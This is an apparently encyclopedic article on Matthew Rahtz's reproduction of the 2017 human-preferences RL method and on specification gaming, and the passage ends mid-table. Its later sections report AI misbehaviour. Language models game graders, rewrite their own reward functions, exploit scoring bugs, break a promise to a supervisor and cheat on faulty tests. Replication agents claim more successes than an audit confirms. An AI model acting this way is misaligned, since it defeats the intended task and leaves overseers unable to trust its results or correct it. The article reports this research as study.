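# Matthew Rahtz on specification gaming and reproducing deep reinforcement learning safety work

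## Matthew Rahtz and the problem of telling an agent what to do

Matthew Rahtz is a machine-learning engineer and a former member of the safety research staff at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. In April 2018 he published *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, a blog post about rebuilding, as a side project, a method for training software agents from human choices. The method came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Much of Rahtz's later work concerned much the same difficulty, which is that people can often tell whether a machine is doing what they want without knowing how to write that down as a formula.

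The post's readers were mostly people about to try something similar. Achiam (2018) lists it among the references in *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, OpenAI's guide for newcomers to the field, and warns that broken deep RL code almost always fails silently, meaning the program runs, but the agent never learns. *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recommends it as the first of two posts that software engineers should read to find out whether they would like the daily work. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, also built its own research version on top of Rahtz's code, with Cody Wild doing most of the rewriting in spring 2020.

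### A short record

Rahtz's blog, Amid Fish, has ten posts, dated from February 2015 to March 2021. The early ones cover topics such as synthesising guitar sounds in JavaScript. Later ones cover machine-learning tools and working habits, and the last is a review of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. None has a title about AI risk or governance, and web searches for Rahtz's name together with DeepMind, AI safety and the forums where safety researchers post found no personal statement on either subject elsewhere. Nearly everything else on record has several authors, so readers can't infer Rahtz's own opinions from it.

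Rahtz studied in Zürich. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (Rahtz, Fang and colleagues, 2019) lists Rahtz at the Institute of Neuroinformatics, which belongs to both the University of Zürich and ETH Zürich. The three co-authors were at Berkeley, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI supported the work, which let a person build up an agent's skills in stages. In April 2020 Rahtz was one of nine people credited on DeepMind's article *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Two years later Rahtz, now listed at DeepMind, was first author of *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), on teaching an agent about dangers before it meets them.

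In 2023 Rahtz turned to interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. *Tracr* (2023), by Lindner, Kramár, Farquhar, Rahtz, McGrath and Mikulik, introduced a program that compiles human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Researchers can then test interpretability tools on a model whose workings they already know. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues disabled one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues applied techniques that others had tried only on small models to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to study how it picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question. Rahtz has also co-written research on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

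### Rewards, and why a backflip is a hard case

OpenAI's *Spinning Up in Deep RL* defines reinforcement learning (RL) as a way of teaching agents to solve tasks by trial and error. Deep RL does this with neural networks. In the simplest game in Rahtz's 2018 project, for example, the agent has to move a dot to the centre of a square.

At each step the agent receives an observation (where the dot is), takes an action (a small move) and gets back a number, the reward. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. For the dot game it could be minus the distance to the centre, so a dot three units away gives a reward of −3 and a dot in the middle gives 0. The agent's rule for choosing a move based on what it observes is its policy. An untrained policy moves the dot more or less at random. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to make moves that led to more reward more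 likely, until the policy reliably moves the dot right when it is left of centre.

The network starts with random weights, and the agent explores by making random moves. The computer generates both from a number called the random seed, so the same code on the same task can produce very different results with a different seed. When Rahtz reran three copies of a dot-game job that had once worked, only one succeeded. A single good run may therefore be luck. Achiam tells researchers to run everything with at least three seeds, and with ten or more if they want to be thorough.

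In the dot game the reward function is no trouble, because a single measurement captures the whole goal. A backflip is another matter. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of the new method, staff described spending two hours writing a reward function by hand to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, flip backwards. They ended up with this:

reward = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s)

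Here b is how fast the body rotates backwards, h is its height, v adds up each joint's action multiplied by that joint's speed, and s is how fast the robot slides backwards. The robot does flip with this formula, but OpenAI judged the result a lot less elegant than the flip its robot learned from human feedback. That is fairly easy to believe, since the formula has no term for the landing. The number 0.05 also doesn't follow from the ordinary idea of a backflip.

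The usual alternative to a formula is a demonstration. An agent can copy it, or an algorithm can infer a reward function from it. Demonstrations work badly when people cannot perform the task themselves, and few people can demonstrate a flip with a one-legged robot. But they can watch two attempts and pick the better one, which is all the 2017 method requires of them.

### How the 2017 method works

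Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-written reward function with a second neural network, the reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict reward. (Rahtz's code calls it the reward predictor.) Training goes round a loop:

1. The agent acts in its environment under its current policy, and the software records what it does.
2. The software cuts out pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie or declines to compare them. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards pairs that the person could not compare.
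3. The reward model trains on all the choices collected so far.
4. An ordinary RL algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as it can. The improved policy produces new clips, and the loop starts again.

In practice all of this runs at the same time, with clips, choices and updated reward models flowing between the parts.

The third step needs some way of getting from "this clip is better" to a number. The reward model assigns a predicted reward to every moment of a clip. Call the sum over clip A R_A, and the sum over clip B R_B. The model then predicts how likely the person is to choose A:

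P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose R_A is 2 and R_B is 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 10.11, gives a predicted probability of about 0.73 that the person chooses A. Training changes the network only a little if the person chooses A, but if the person chooses B, the error is larger, and training lowers the predicted reward of A and raises that of B. Over hundreds of choices, the network has to learn which features of individual moments explain the person's choices between whole clips.

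This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise comparisons into scores. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other. Because only the gap matters, clips with sums of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. The choices therefore don't determine where zero lies, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them.

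They also allowed for careless raters. Under the plain formula, a mistake is nearly impossible once the gap between two clips is large enough, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. So when fitting the model, they assumed that one answer in ten is a coin toss. This lowers the 0.73 in the example above to about 0.71 and prevents any prediction from exceeding 0.95. Without the allowance, a single mistake on an easy pair could badly distort the reward model.

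To save the rater's time, the researchers trained several reward models, typically three, and asked them about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In their tests, this gave worse results on some tasks than picking pairs at random.

The researchers took care to leave the agent no other source of information about the goal. They covered the on-screen score in Atari games with a black patch. In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, and the agent could learn from that alone that falling is bad, so they removed those endings too.

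### What the experiments found

The team tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a true reward function, which the researchers used for scoring and hid from agents trained with the method. They compared agents trained on human choices with agents trained on synthetic preferences, where a program chose the clip that earned more reward, and with agents trained by ordinary RL on the true reward.

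On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary RL. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success, which is known as reward shaping. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. The instructions for Ant had asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this also turned out to be useful reward shaping.

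The Atari games were harder. Human raters made 5,500 comparisons per game, and on most games the agents did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of synthetic choices. With 3,300 synthetic choices, agents matched or nearly matched ordinary RL in Pong and BeamRider. In Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on synthetic choices improved a lot but never got that close. The human-trained agent failed to get past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In the racing game Enduro, the human-trained agent beat ordinary RL, because raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, while an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes anything. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) described the weak results more bluntly than the paper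 did, writing that the system did not work at all in a couple of games, "like Qbert and Breakout".

The backflip took 900 choices and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot had about 70 hours of simulated experience. At a second and a half per clip, 900 pairs come to 45 minutes of footage, so the person saw roughly one per cent of what the robot did. With 800 choices, another robot, Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg, and with about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to drive alongside other cars instead of passing them. For the Atari experiments, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* gives the cost of 5,000 choices as about $36 in wages, compared with about $25 for computing. Human judgment had become cheap enough that further reducing the amount needed would soon make little difference.

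Each synthetic curve averages five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari, but each curve for human feedback is a single run. Because a change of seed can alter results substantially, the curves are weak evidence of whether human or synthetic choices work better on any one task. The general finding, that agents can learn from comparisons without seeing the reward, is much better supported, since it held across most of the fifteen tasks. The new behaviours are closer to demonstrations than to measurements. The researchers did the judging for them, so they don't show how well an outsider could have taught the backflip.

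Two failures from the same work bear directly on what Rahtz did later. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Leike and colleagues explained that the agent keeps exploring after the feedback ends, so the reward model has to predict rewards for situations nobody has judged, and some of its predictions are too high. The policy then learns to reach those situations. Continued feedback lets a person notice and correct this.

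In the other case, more feedback would not have helped, because the raters misjudged what they saw. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on screen. The raters approved of this, and the reward model learned from their approval. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

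The method's largest use has been in language models. Zhang's 2026 course *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* covers its development from a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, and then to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's reason for collecting preferences is that nobody can write down a precise objective for a good answer, which is the same reason that applied to the backflip.

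## Rebuilding the human-preferences method: what worked, what broke and what it cost

Rahtz rebuilt the 2017 method because people recommend reproducing papers as a way to get better at machine learning. The finished code trained agents to move a dot to the middle of a square, play Pong, and keep level with other cars in Enduro. This showed that someone else could make the method work, but none of these tasks involves a simulated robot, so Rahtz did not check most of its published results.

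### The code and its three milestones

The code splits the training loop into processes that run at the same time. A group of workers plays the game and trains the policy with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard RL algorithm. Rahtz adapted OpenAI's published code for this part. An interface collects the choices from a person or a program, and a separate process trains the reward predictor on them.

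These processes pass clips and choices to each other through queues. The workers produce far more clips than anyone could judge, so they drop a clip when the queue is full and keep playing. Choices take a person's time, so the interface never drops one and instead waits for space in the queue. The workers also need the reward predictor to score their play, so they keep their own copy of the network, which TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, updates during training.

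The dot game took about an hour to learn on a machine with a graphics processor (GPU), and Pong took about 13 hours on 16 ordinary processor cores. Both used synthetic preferences, while Enduro used a person's choices and took about two and a half hours. The person spent the first hour judging 500 pairs of clips from an agent that drove at random. The reward predictor then trained on those choices for half an hour, and the policy trained for another hour while the person kept choosing. Rahtz also put a time limit on the game so that the weather never changed, because background changes had confused the agent in the original experiment.

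Rahtz cautioned that the network in Enduro may simply have memorised the answers, because by the end the person had judged clips covering nearly every position a car could take on the track. In Pong, the predicted reward seemed to rise slightly whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game rewards only points. That would be the kind of reward shaping that Christiano and colleagues suspected, but Rahtz judged this from a graph and did not test it.

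### What Rahtz left out

The code reached these milestones without several parts of the original method. To stop the reward model from fitting quirks in a small set of choices, Rahtz used only dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training, while Christiano and colleagues combined it with two other techniques. Rahtz asked for choices at a constant rate, while Christiano and colleagues asked for fewer as training went on, so that in the Atari games the rate had halved after five million frames. Rahtz also used a single reward model and picked clips at random, because early experiments suggested that this worked more often than the original method of picking clips on which several models disagreed.

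Finally, Rahtz left out the allowance for human error, which assumes that one answer in ten is random. He could not see how to add it in a way that would affect the gradients, which determine how far the training algorithm adjusts each weight.

The allowance does affect them, as a short calculation shows. Let d be the total predicted reward of the clip the person chose, minus that of the other clip. The plain formula gives the person's choice a probability of s = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), and training minimises −log s. The gradient with respect to d then has size 1 − s. With the allowance, the probability becomes P = 0.9s + 0.05, training minimises −log P, and the gradient has size

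0.9 × s × (1 − s) / (0.9s + 0.05)

| Predicted gap d in favour of the chosen clip | Gradient, plain formula | Gradient, with the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (the model mildly agrees) | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| −1 (the model mildly disagrees) | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| −5 (the model strongly disagrees) | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| −10 (the model finds the choice absurd) | 1.00 | 0.001 |

The two versions hardly differ while the model and the person roughly agree. But when the model rates the chosen clip 5 points lower, the plain formula produces a gradient towards the person's answer that is about nine times as large. The allowance therefore limits the damage if the person pressed the wrong key, but slows the correction if the person was right and the model badly wrong. The allowance is applied inside the logarithm, so its effect depends on how low a probability the model gave the person's choice. Applying the 10%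 to the loss as a whole would have made little difference, because it would have shrunk every gradient by the same tenth.

Neither project settles whether the allowance for mistaken choices helps in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports six experiments that each remove or replace one part of the method, but none removes the allowance. In Rahtz's dot game and Pong, a program made the choices without mistakes, so there was nothing to allow for. An update beside Rahtz's remark about the gradients now links to issue 8 on the project's tracker, so the question evidently came up again.

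The omissions also carried over to a later version of the code, which Wild rewrote at Berkeley so that researchers could use other RL algorithms and games, and start from a policy they had already trained. The documentation for that version, which shares the 2017 paper's title, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, lists the same four departures and repeats the remark about gradients, but not the update. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the Berkeley code was last changed in July 2021.

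### Bugs that left no trace

The worst bug delayed Rahtz by a couple of months. Neural networks usually learn better when their inputs are on a standard scale, so programmers normalise them by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. Rahtz's code sent images of the game to both the policy and the reward predictor, but Rahtz had forgotten to normalise them for the reward predictor. The code also scaled the predicted rewards incorrectly. Training failed, but the reward predictor still guessed the choices accurately, so it seemed to be working.

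Rahtz found the clue by giving the network the difference between successive frames instead of the frames themselves, which improved training a great deal. Rahtz was tempted to keep the change and move on, but could not see why it should matter so much in such a simple game. Eventually Rahtz realised that subtracting one frame from the next cancels out the background, which suggested a problem with the scale of the images.

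Rahtz found another bug during the final clean-up. The reward predictor should process both clips of a pair identically, but his dropout code switched off different units for each clip. Fixing this completely broke training, and once again the predictor's accuracy looked the same as before. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* does not explain why.

Accuracy, the obvious thing to check in both cases, is a poor test of a reward model because it depends only on which clip gets the higher total reward. The policy trains on the predicted reward at every moment, and two models can rank every pair of clips the same way while predicting quite different rewards at individual moments.

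### How much was luck

Rahtz didn't discover how unreliable the dot game was until near the end, when he was writing automated tests and only one of three reruns succeeded. Three runs are too few to estimate the true success rate well, since a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. But if the rate really was one in three, someone testing the code with three seeds would see all three fail about 30% of the time, and might look for a bug that did not exist.

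Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, found the same instability in code by leading researchers, so one person's trouble with it may not be due to inexperience alone. They trained the simulated robot Half-Cheetah ten times with TRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, changing only the random seed. Then they split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), even though both groups came from the same program. Anyone who compares two algorithms on five seeds each could therefore find, and publish, a difference caused only by the seeds.

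They also ran three published versions of TRPO on Half-Cheetah with the same settings, and the average final scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. With another algorithm, DDPG, multiplying every reward by a small enough constant stopped the robot from learning, even though this doesn't change which behaviour is best. So a scaling mistake could plausibly have delayed Rahtz by two months.

Running several processes at once adds another source of variation. Huang, Weng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Cleanba* that common designs for spreading RL over several processes can give results that don't reproduce even with fixed settings. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues reported that the reward model typically processed one choice for every ten agent steps on their hardware. A faster GPU would change that ratio, and therefore the training, even if every setting in the code stayed the same.

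### Eight months and $850

Rahtz had planned for three months of spare-time work and thought that estimate was pessimistic, but the project took about eight months. Life outside the project caused some of the delay, but Rahtz had also underestimated how long debugging would take. Getting the code to work on a supposedly simple game took four times as long as writing the code.

Rahtz spent about $850 on cloud computing, on top of 1,500 hours on a university cluster. He gave the example of testing one idea on Pong. A run took 10 hours with 16 workers, or 160 hours of processor time, so three seeds took 480 hours and cost about $15. At that price, $850 pays for about 57 tests. Christiano and colleagues quoted $25 of computing for an Atari game, but that was the price of a single run once they had a method that worked, and Rahtz spent most of his money getting to that point.

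Much of Rahtz's advice follows from the length of the runs. Trying things is the quickest way to find a bug when a program gives an answer in seconds, but when each run takes ten hours, testing one guess a night can take up a week without finding the cause. Rahtz made better progress after beginning to spend half an hour or more listing possible causes before starting a run, and sometimes several days thinking without starting any.

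That only works with good notes, because the evidence for a bug may turn up weeks apart. Rahtz settled on four logs:

- the specific output to work on at the moment
- thoughts and hypotheses, written down as they came
- the runs in progress, each with the question it was meant to answer
- the results, sorted by type of run

Rahtz also recommended recording as many measurements as possible during a run, including ones that seem unrelated to learning. For several months, Rahtz ignored a small, steady fall in frames per second that turned out to come from a bug in how the program shared work between threads. Of the usual measurements, the policy's entropy (the randomness of its choices) showed much sooner than the score whether training was making progress.

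Before each run, Rahtz would ask how surprising a failure would be. If the answer was "not very", he would imagine that the run had already failed, think of the likely reason and fix it. Five minutes of this could save a night of computing.

Rahtz also advised against writing your own RL algorithm when it is only one part of a larger system. If the system fails, you can't tell whether the fault lies in the algorithm or elsewhere. The three versions of TRPO suggest that published code doesn't remove this problem entirely, but a programmer can at least check that the code learns the task from the ordinary reward, which Rahtz recommended doing before anything else. He also recommended choosing papers whose methods have few components, and the 2017 method has many.

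Rahtz kept working on the same practical problems afterwards. *Machine Learning Productivity Hacks*, a 2019 blog post, describes small tools for fetching videos from remote machines, plotting results quickly and sending alerts when runs crash. Rahtz guessed that the first two saved about 15 minutes a day, but cared more about no longer dreading the daily check on runs. Rahtz also co-wrote PEP 646, a change to the Python language that lets programmers include an array's shape in its type. A checking tool can then catch some mismatched arrays before the program runs, which is useful in machine learning because such mismatches often produce wrong numbers without an error message.

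Rahtz was ambivalent about whether the project had been worth it. It had clearly improved Rahtz's engineering, but Rahtz had hoped to get better at research and saw little progress there. The harder part of research seemed to be finding ideas that are interesting but small enough to carry out, and rebuilding someone else's idea gives no practice in that. Reading influential papers and writing critical summaries might have taught more. For someone who wants to improve at both engineering and research, Rahtz suggested extending a paper that already comes with clean code.

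### Handing the work to AI agents

AI agents, programs that use language models to write code and run experiments on their own, can now attempt much of this work. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and chose in advance one result from each paper for the agent to match. When the original researchers had released their code, data and trained model, the best agent succeeded on 41% of papers. When it had to train the model itself, the rate fell to 27%. In the case closest to Rahtz's project, where the agent had no code and had to implement the method from the paper, the best rate was 15%. An attempt cost about $12 on average.

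Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so these agents were not the strongest available. How the agents failed is probably more informative than the percentages. Their most common mistake was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In the successful runs that required rebuilding something, the agents made such a check before using much computing time. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so the agents mostly gave up, or thought they had finished, long before the budget ran out. They claimed 128 successes, but the audit found 73.

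Scores are higher when agents get partial credit. In *PaperBench*, an earlier benchmark, agents replicate 20 papers from scratch and are graded against a detailed checklist. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model and the only one on LLM Stats' *PaperBench* leaderboard, scores 63.5%. *RECLAIM* also had 76 near misses in its 400 runs, where the agent carried out the right experiment but got a number too far from the published one. With one attempt per paper and no human attempt for comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell how many of these were caused by the agent's mistakes and how many by the seed or the hardware. Automation has made the experiments cheaper to run, but it hasn't removed the problem that Henderson and colleagues described.

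A larger reproduction effort shows the same thing. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, August 2026) describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check papers from a major machine-learning conference. They fully reproduced 266 of the 2,226 papers they examined. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the errors participants reported turned out not to be errors.

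Better record-keeping seems to help agents, as it helped Rahtz. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) introduces a procedure that makes an agent store evidence for each claim, because the agent's closing message is not enough to show that the work is done. According to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agents matched all 158 of their recorded targets in twelve runs over four papers. This result is less impressive because the runs differed in how they divided a paper into targets and in how close their numbers came.

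Rahtz's distinction between engineering and research has held up well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked members of the original teams to grade the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help, although 9 of the 11 people surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and when reviews pointed out a weak design, they added caveats instead of changing it.

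Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and stronger models have appeared since. But repeating one experiment with a different model and different software gave much the same result. *Automating ML for Science* (October 2026) describes similar behaviour on tasks where agents try to improve a score: they start with varied ideas, then settle into trying one combination of settings after another. They also judge novelty poorly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeatedly presented a cosine learning-rate schedule (a routine, long-established way of reducing the size of training steps) as a creative breakthrough.

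## Specification gaming: when the stated objective is met and the intended one is not

In specification gaming, the training works and the agent collects plenty of reward, but the objective the designer stated isn't the one they intended. The bugs in Rahtz's code, by contrast, usually kept the agent from learning anything. DeepMind's 2020 article on specification gaming doesn't list what each of its nine authors contributed, so Rahtz's share is unknown.

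Specification gaming also happens outside software, as when a student copies a classmate's homework and gets the marks without learning the material. By April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples from AI, and the article uses a handful of them to explain what causes specification gaming.

### When a loophole is a success

In one example, a robot arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking the block up and placing it is fairly hard, so the arm flipped it over instead, which left the bottom face facing up.

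Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wants. Finding a loophole is a good sign if the designer is using a game or a simulated robot to test how well an RL algorithm finds reward, but it is no use if they want the blocks stacked. In the second case, Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification, not the algorithm. They use "task specification" broadly to include the training environment and any extra rewards as well as the main reward function.

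Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, which AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts and proved pivotal. Both solutions were unexpected and earned reward, and the researchers admit that they have no objective way to distinguish good surprises from bad ones. It is hard to see how they could, because the difference depends on what the designer wanted, and the agent's reward contains only what the designer wrote down. In Go these are the same, because the rules define winning exactly.

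### Where objectives go wrong

The first cause the article gives is bad reward shaping. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent learned to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over.

An invented example shows why this can be the best policy. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, so that a reward loses 1% of its value for every step the agent has to wait for it. A target worth 1 that the boat can hit every five steps, forever, is worth

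1 + 0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 20

A single prize of 10 for finishing is worth at most 10, so the boat should circle. Raising the prize to 25 may not help either. If the finish is 100 steps away, discounting reduces the 25 to about 9, and the designer would need a prize of about 56 to make racing worthwhile.

Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping can change the best policy unless it is "potential-based". Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out this condition in 1999. The designer gives every state a score Φ, called its potential, and pays the agent only for changes in it:

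F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

Here F is the extra reward for a step and γ is the discount factor, which is 0.99 in this example. Let the potential be 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. Reaching the target then gives an extra reward of 0.99, and leaving it on the next step gives −1. The −1 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.99 and cancels the gain, which means the agent gets no net extra reward for circling.

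The same cancellation happens along any route. Over T steps the extra rewards add up to γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), and the first term approaches 0 as T grows. (If the task can end, the designer has to give the final state a potential of 0.) The remaining term depends only on where the agent started, so this kind of shaping can make a task easier to learn without changing which policy is best. A learned reward model doesn't have to take this form. Christiano and colleagues suspected that accidental shaping had helped in their robot tasks, but it could have hurt instead.

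A designer can also describe the final outcome incompletely, as in the article's Lego arm example. A fuller description would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Conditions like these are easy to leave out because a person asked to stack two blocks wouldn't think of turning one over.

The article's account of the Lego reward was slightly misleading. One reader asked why the arm had not put the red block upside down on top of the blue one, which would have raised the bottom face further. The authors replied that the reward was not proportional to height. The arm got a fixed shaping reward for grasping the block, which it received once the bottom face was more than 3 cm up. Flipping the block earned all of this reward and extra height earned nothing, which makes the flip less strange. The case also partly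 resembles the boat, since the arm exploited a reward for an intermediate step.

Learning the reward from people's choices, as in the 2017 method, avoids having to list every condition, but people's judgments have loopholes too. In the article's example, a simulated hand fooled its raters by hovering in front of the camera.

Other cases come from wrong assumptions about the world. In a 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such bugs are relevant outside simulations too, because the underlying problem is a detail the designer never considered, and real systems have plenty of those. For example, someone who builds a system to optimise traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has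 no security holes.

Their last cause is reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by interfering with how that reward is computed or delivered. An agent acting in the real world may be able to affect its own objective, though designers tend to assume it can't. The reward function is stored on a computer and preferences are in people's heads, and the agent may be able to change both. The traffic system could get high reward by giving users good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. In the extreme case, a very advanced system could take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward.

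In 2020 this was mostly a thought experiment. The 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened less than 1% of the time, and the series of tasks was artificial. Still, neither retraining the models not to game nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behavior.

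### What readers objected to

The article ends with three challenges: capturing what people mean by a task in a reward function, avoiding or correcting mistaken assumptions, and preventing tampering. When Krakovna asked safety researchers for comments, one questioned this division, asking why anyone would need to solve the other two challenges if a reward function really captured what people want.

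The authors answered that the article was an introduction for machine-learning researchers and did not claim to offer new concepts or a principled breakdown. They also defended the division on the grounds that capturing the concept is part of designing the specification, while the other two challenges are part of implementing it. For example, a traffic engineer could have a perfect formula for what drivers want and still run it on a computer that the agent can alter.

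That reply seems right, but the levels are harder to separate when the reward is learned. In the case of the hovering hand, the researchers wanted the right thing and asked people the right question, but the error came from the camera angle. It isn't obvious whether that is a mistake of design or implementation.

Another reader asked what an RL researcher should do about specification gaming. In the article's diagram, specification gaming counts as valid within algorithm design, so people who work on algorithms might conclude that they have nothing to contribute. The authors replied that such researchers should be aware of the problem now and, if they ever deploy an advanced system, should look for general solutions and consult the safety literature instead of patching each loophole. That leaves researchers who never deploy anything with very little to do. The article itself contains a better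 answer. It raises the algorithmic question of whether agents could be built to correct false assumptions instead of exploiting them.

### Does the problem grow with capability?

Krakovna and colleagues expected these problems to become more challenging as AI systems become more capable. They reasoned that, given a slightly wrong objective, a weak algorithm may never find the loophole and end up close to the intended behaviour, while a very good one finds an intricate solution that is nothing like it. But more capable systems might also cheat less, because they can more often do the task properly.

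Most of the recent evidence concerns language models, which, unlike the Lego arm, can understand the intended task and still not do it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, described models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code even though they could tell that users didn't want this and disavowed such strategies when asked. Reward hacking is the usual name for specification gaming in this literature.

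A clean test of the forecast would keep the flawed objective fixed and change only the system's capability. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came fairly close in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by comparing versions of one model from different stages of its training. They studied reward-seeking, which means doing what the model believes its grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. In one example, the model answers 4 when a user asks for a random odd number and a stray block of text mentions a grader that rewards even ones.

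To measure the tendency, they made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward one style of code and users, for example, prefer another, while the other copy's documents reverse the two. If each copy then writes the style its graders reward, the model is reward-seeking. They needed two copies because a model that learns what graders like might infer that users like it too.

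The team applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had read that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% if it had read that they reward honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

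This is a partial test of the forecast. The checkpoints all come from one run, so differences between companies or model designs can't explain the result. But later checkpoints are more capable and have also had more practice at pleasing graders, and the experiment can't separate the two. It also measures whose side the model takes, which is not quite the same as finding loopholes. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), adds that the tasks were mostly short and that the increase was unclear on two of the four main coding tests.

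Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured gaming itself in eight settings. In one, a model has to summarise a set of articles, but one of the files is empty. The scoring code only checks the format of each answer, so a model can game it by inventing the missing summary. They compared four pairs of open models before and after RL training for reasoning, and the rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The models without this training sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them, as one would expect from the 2020 article.

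Capability is probably not the whole explanation, though. The gaming rate rose by an average of 301% in coding settings and only 43% elsewhere. The training included many coding problems, so the models may have learned to game there. When the researchers simply let models reason for longer, gaming increased only slightly, and every model gamed less in at least one setting.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents pick up cheating from each other. In 17 experiments, agents got programming problems with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. The main results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, were as follows.

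| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Its own task and a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
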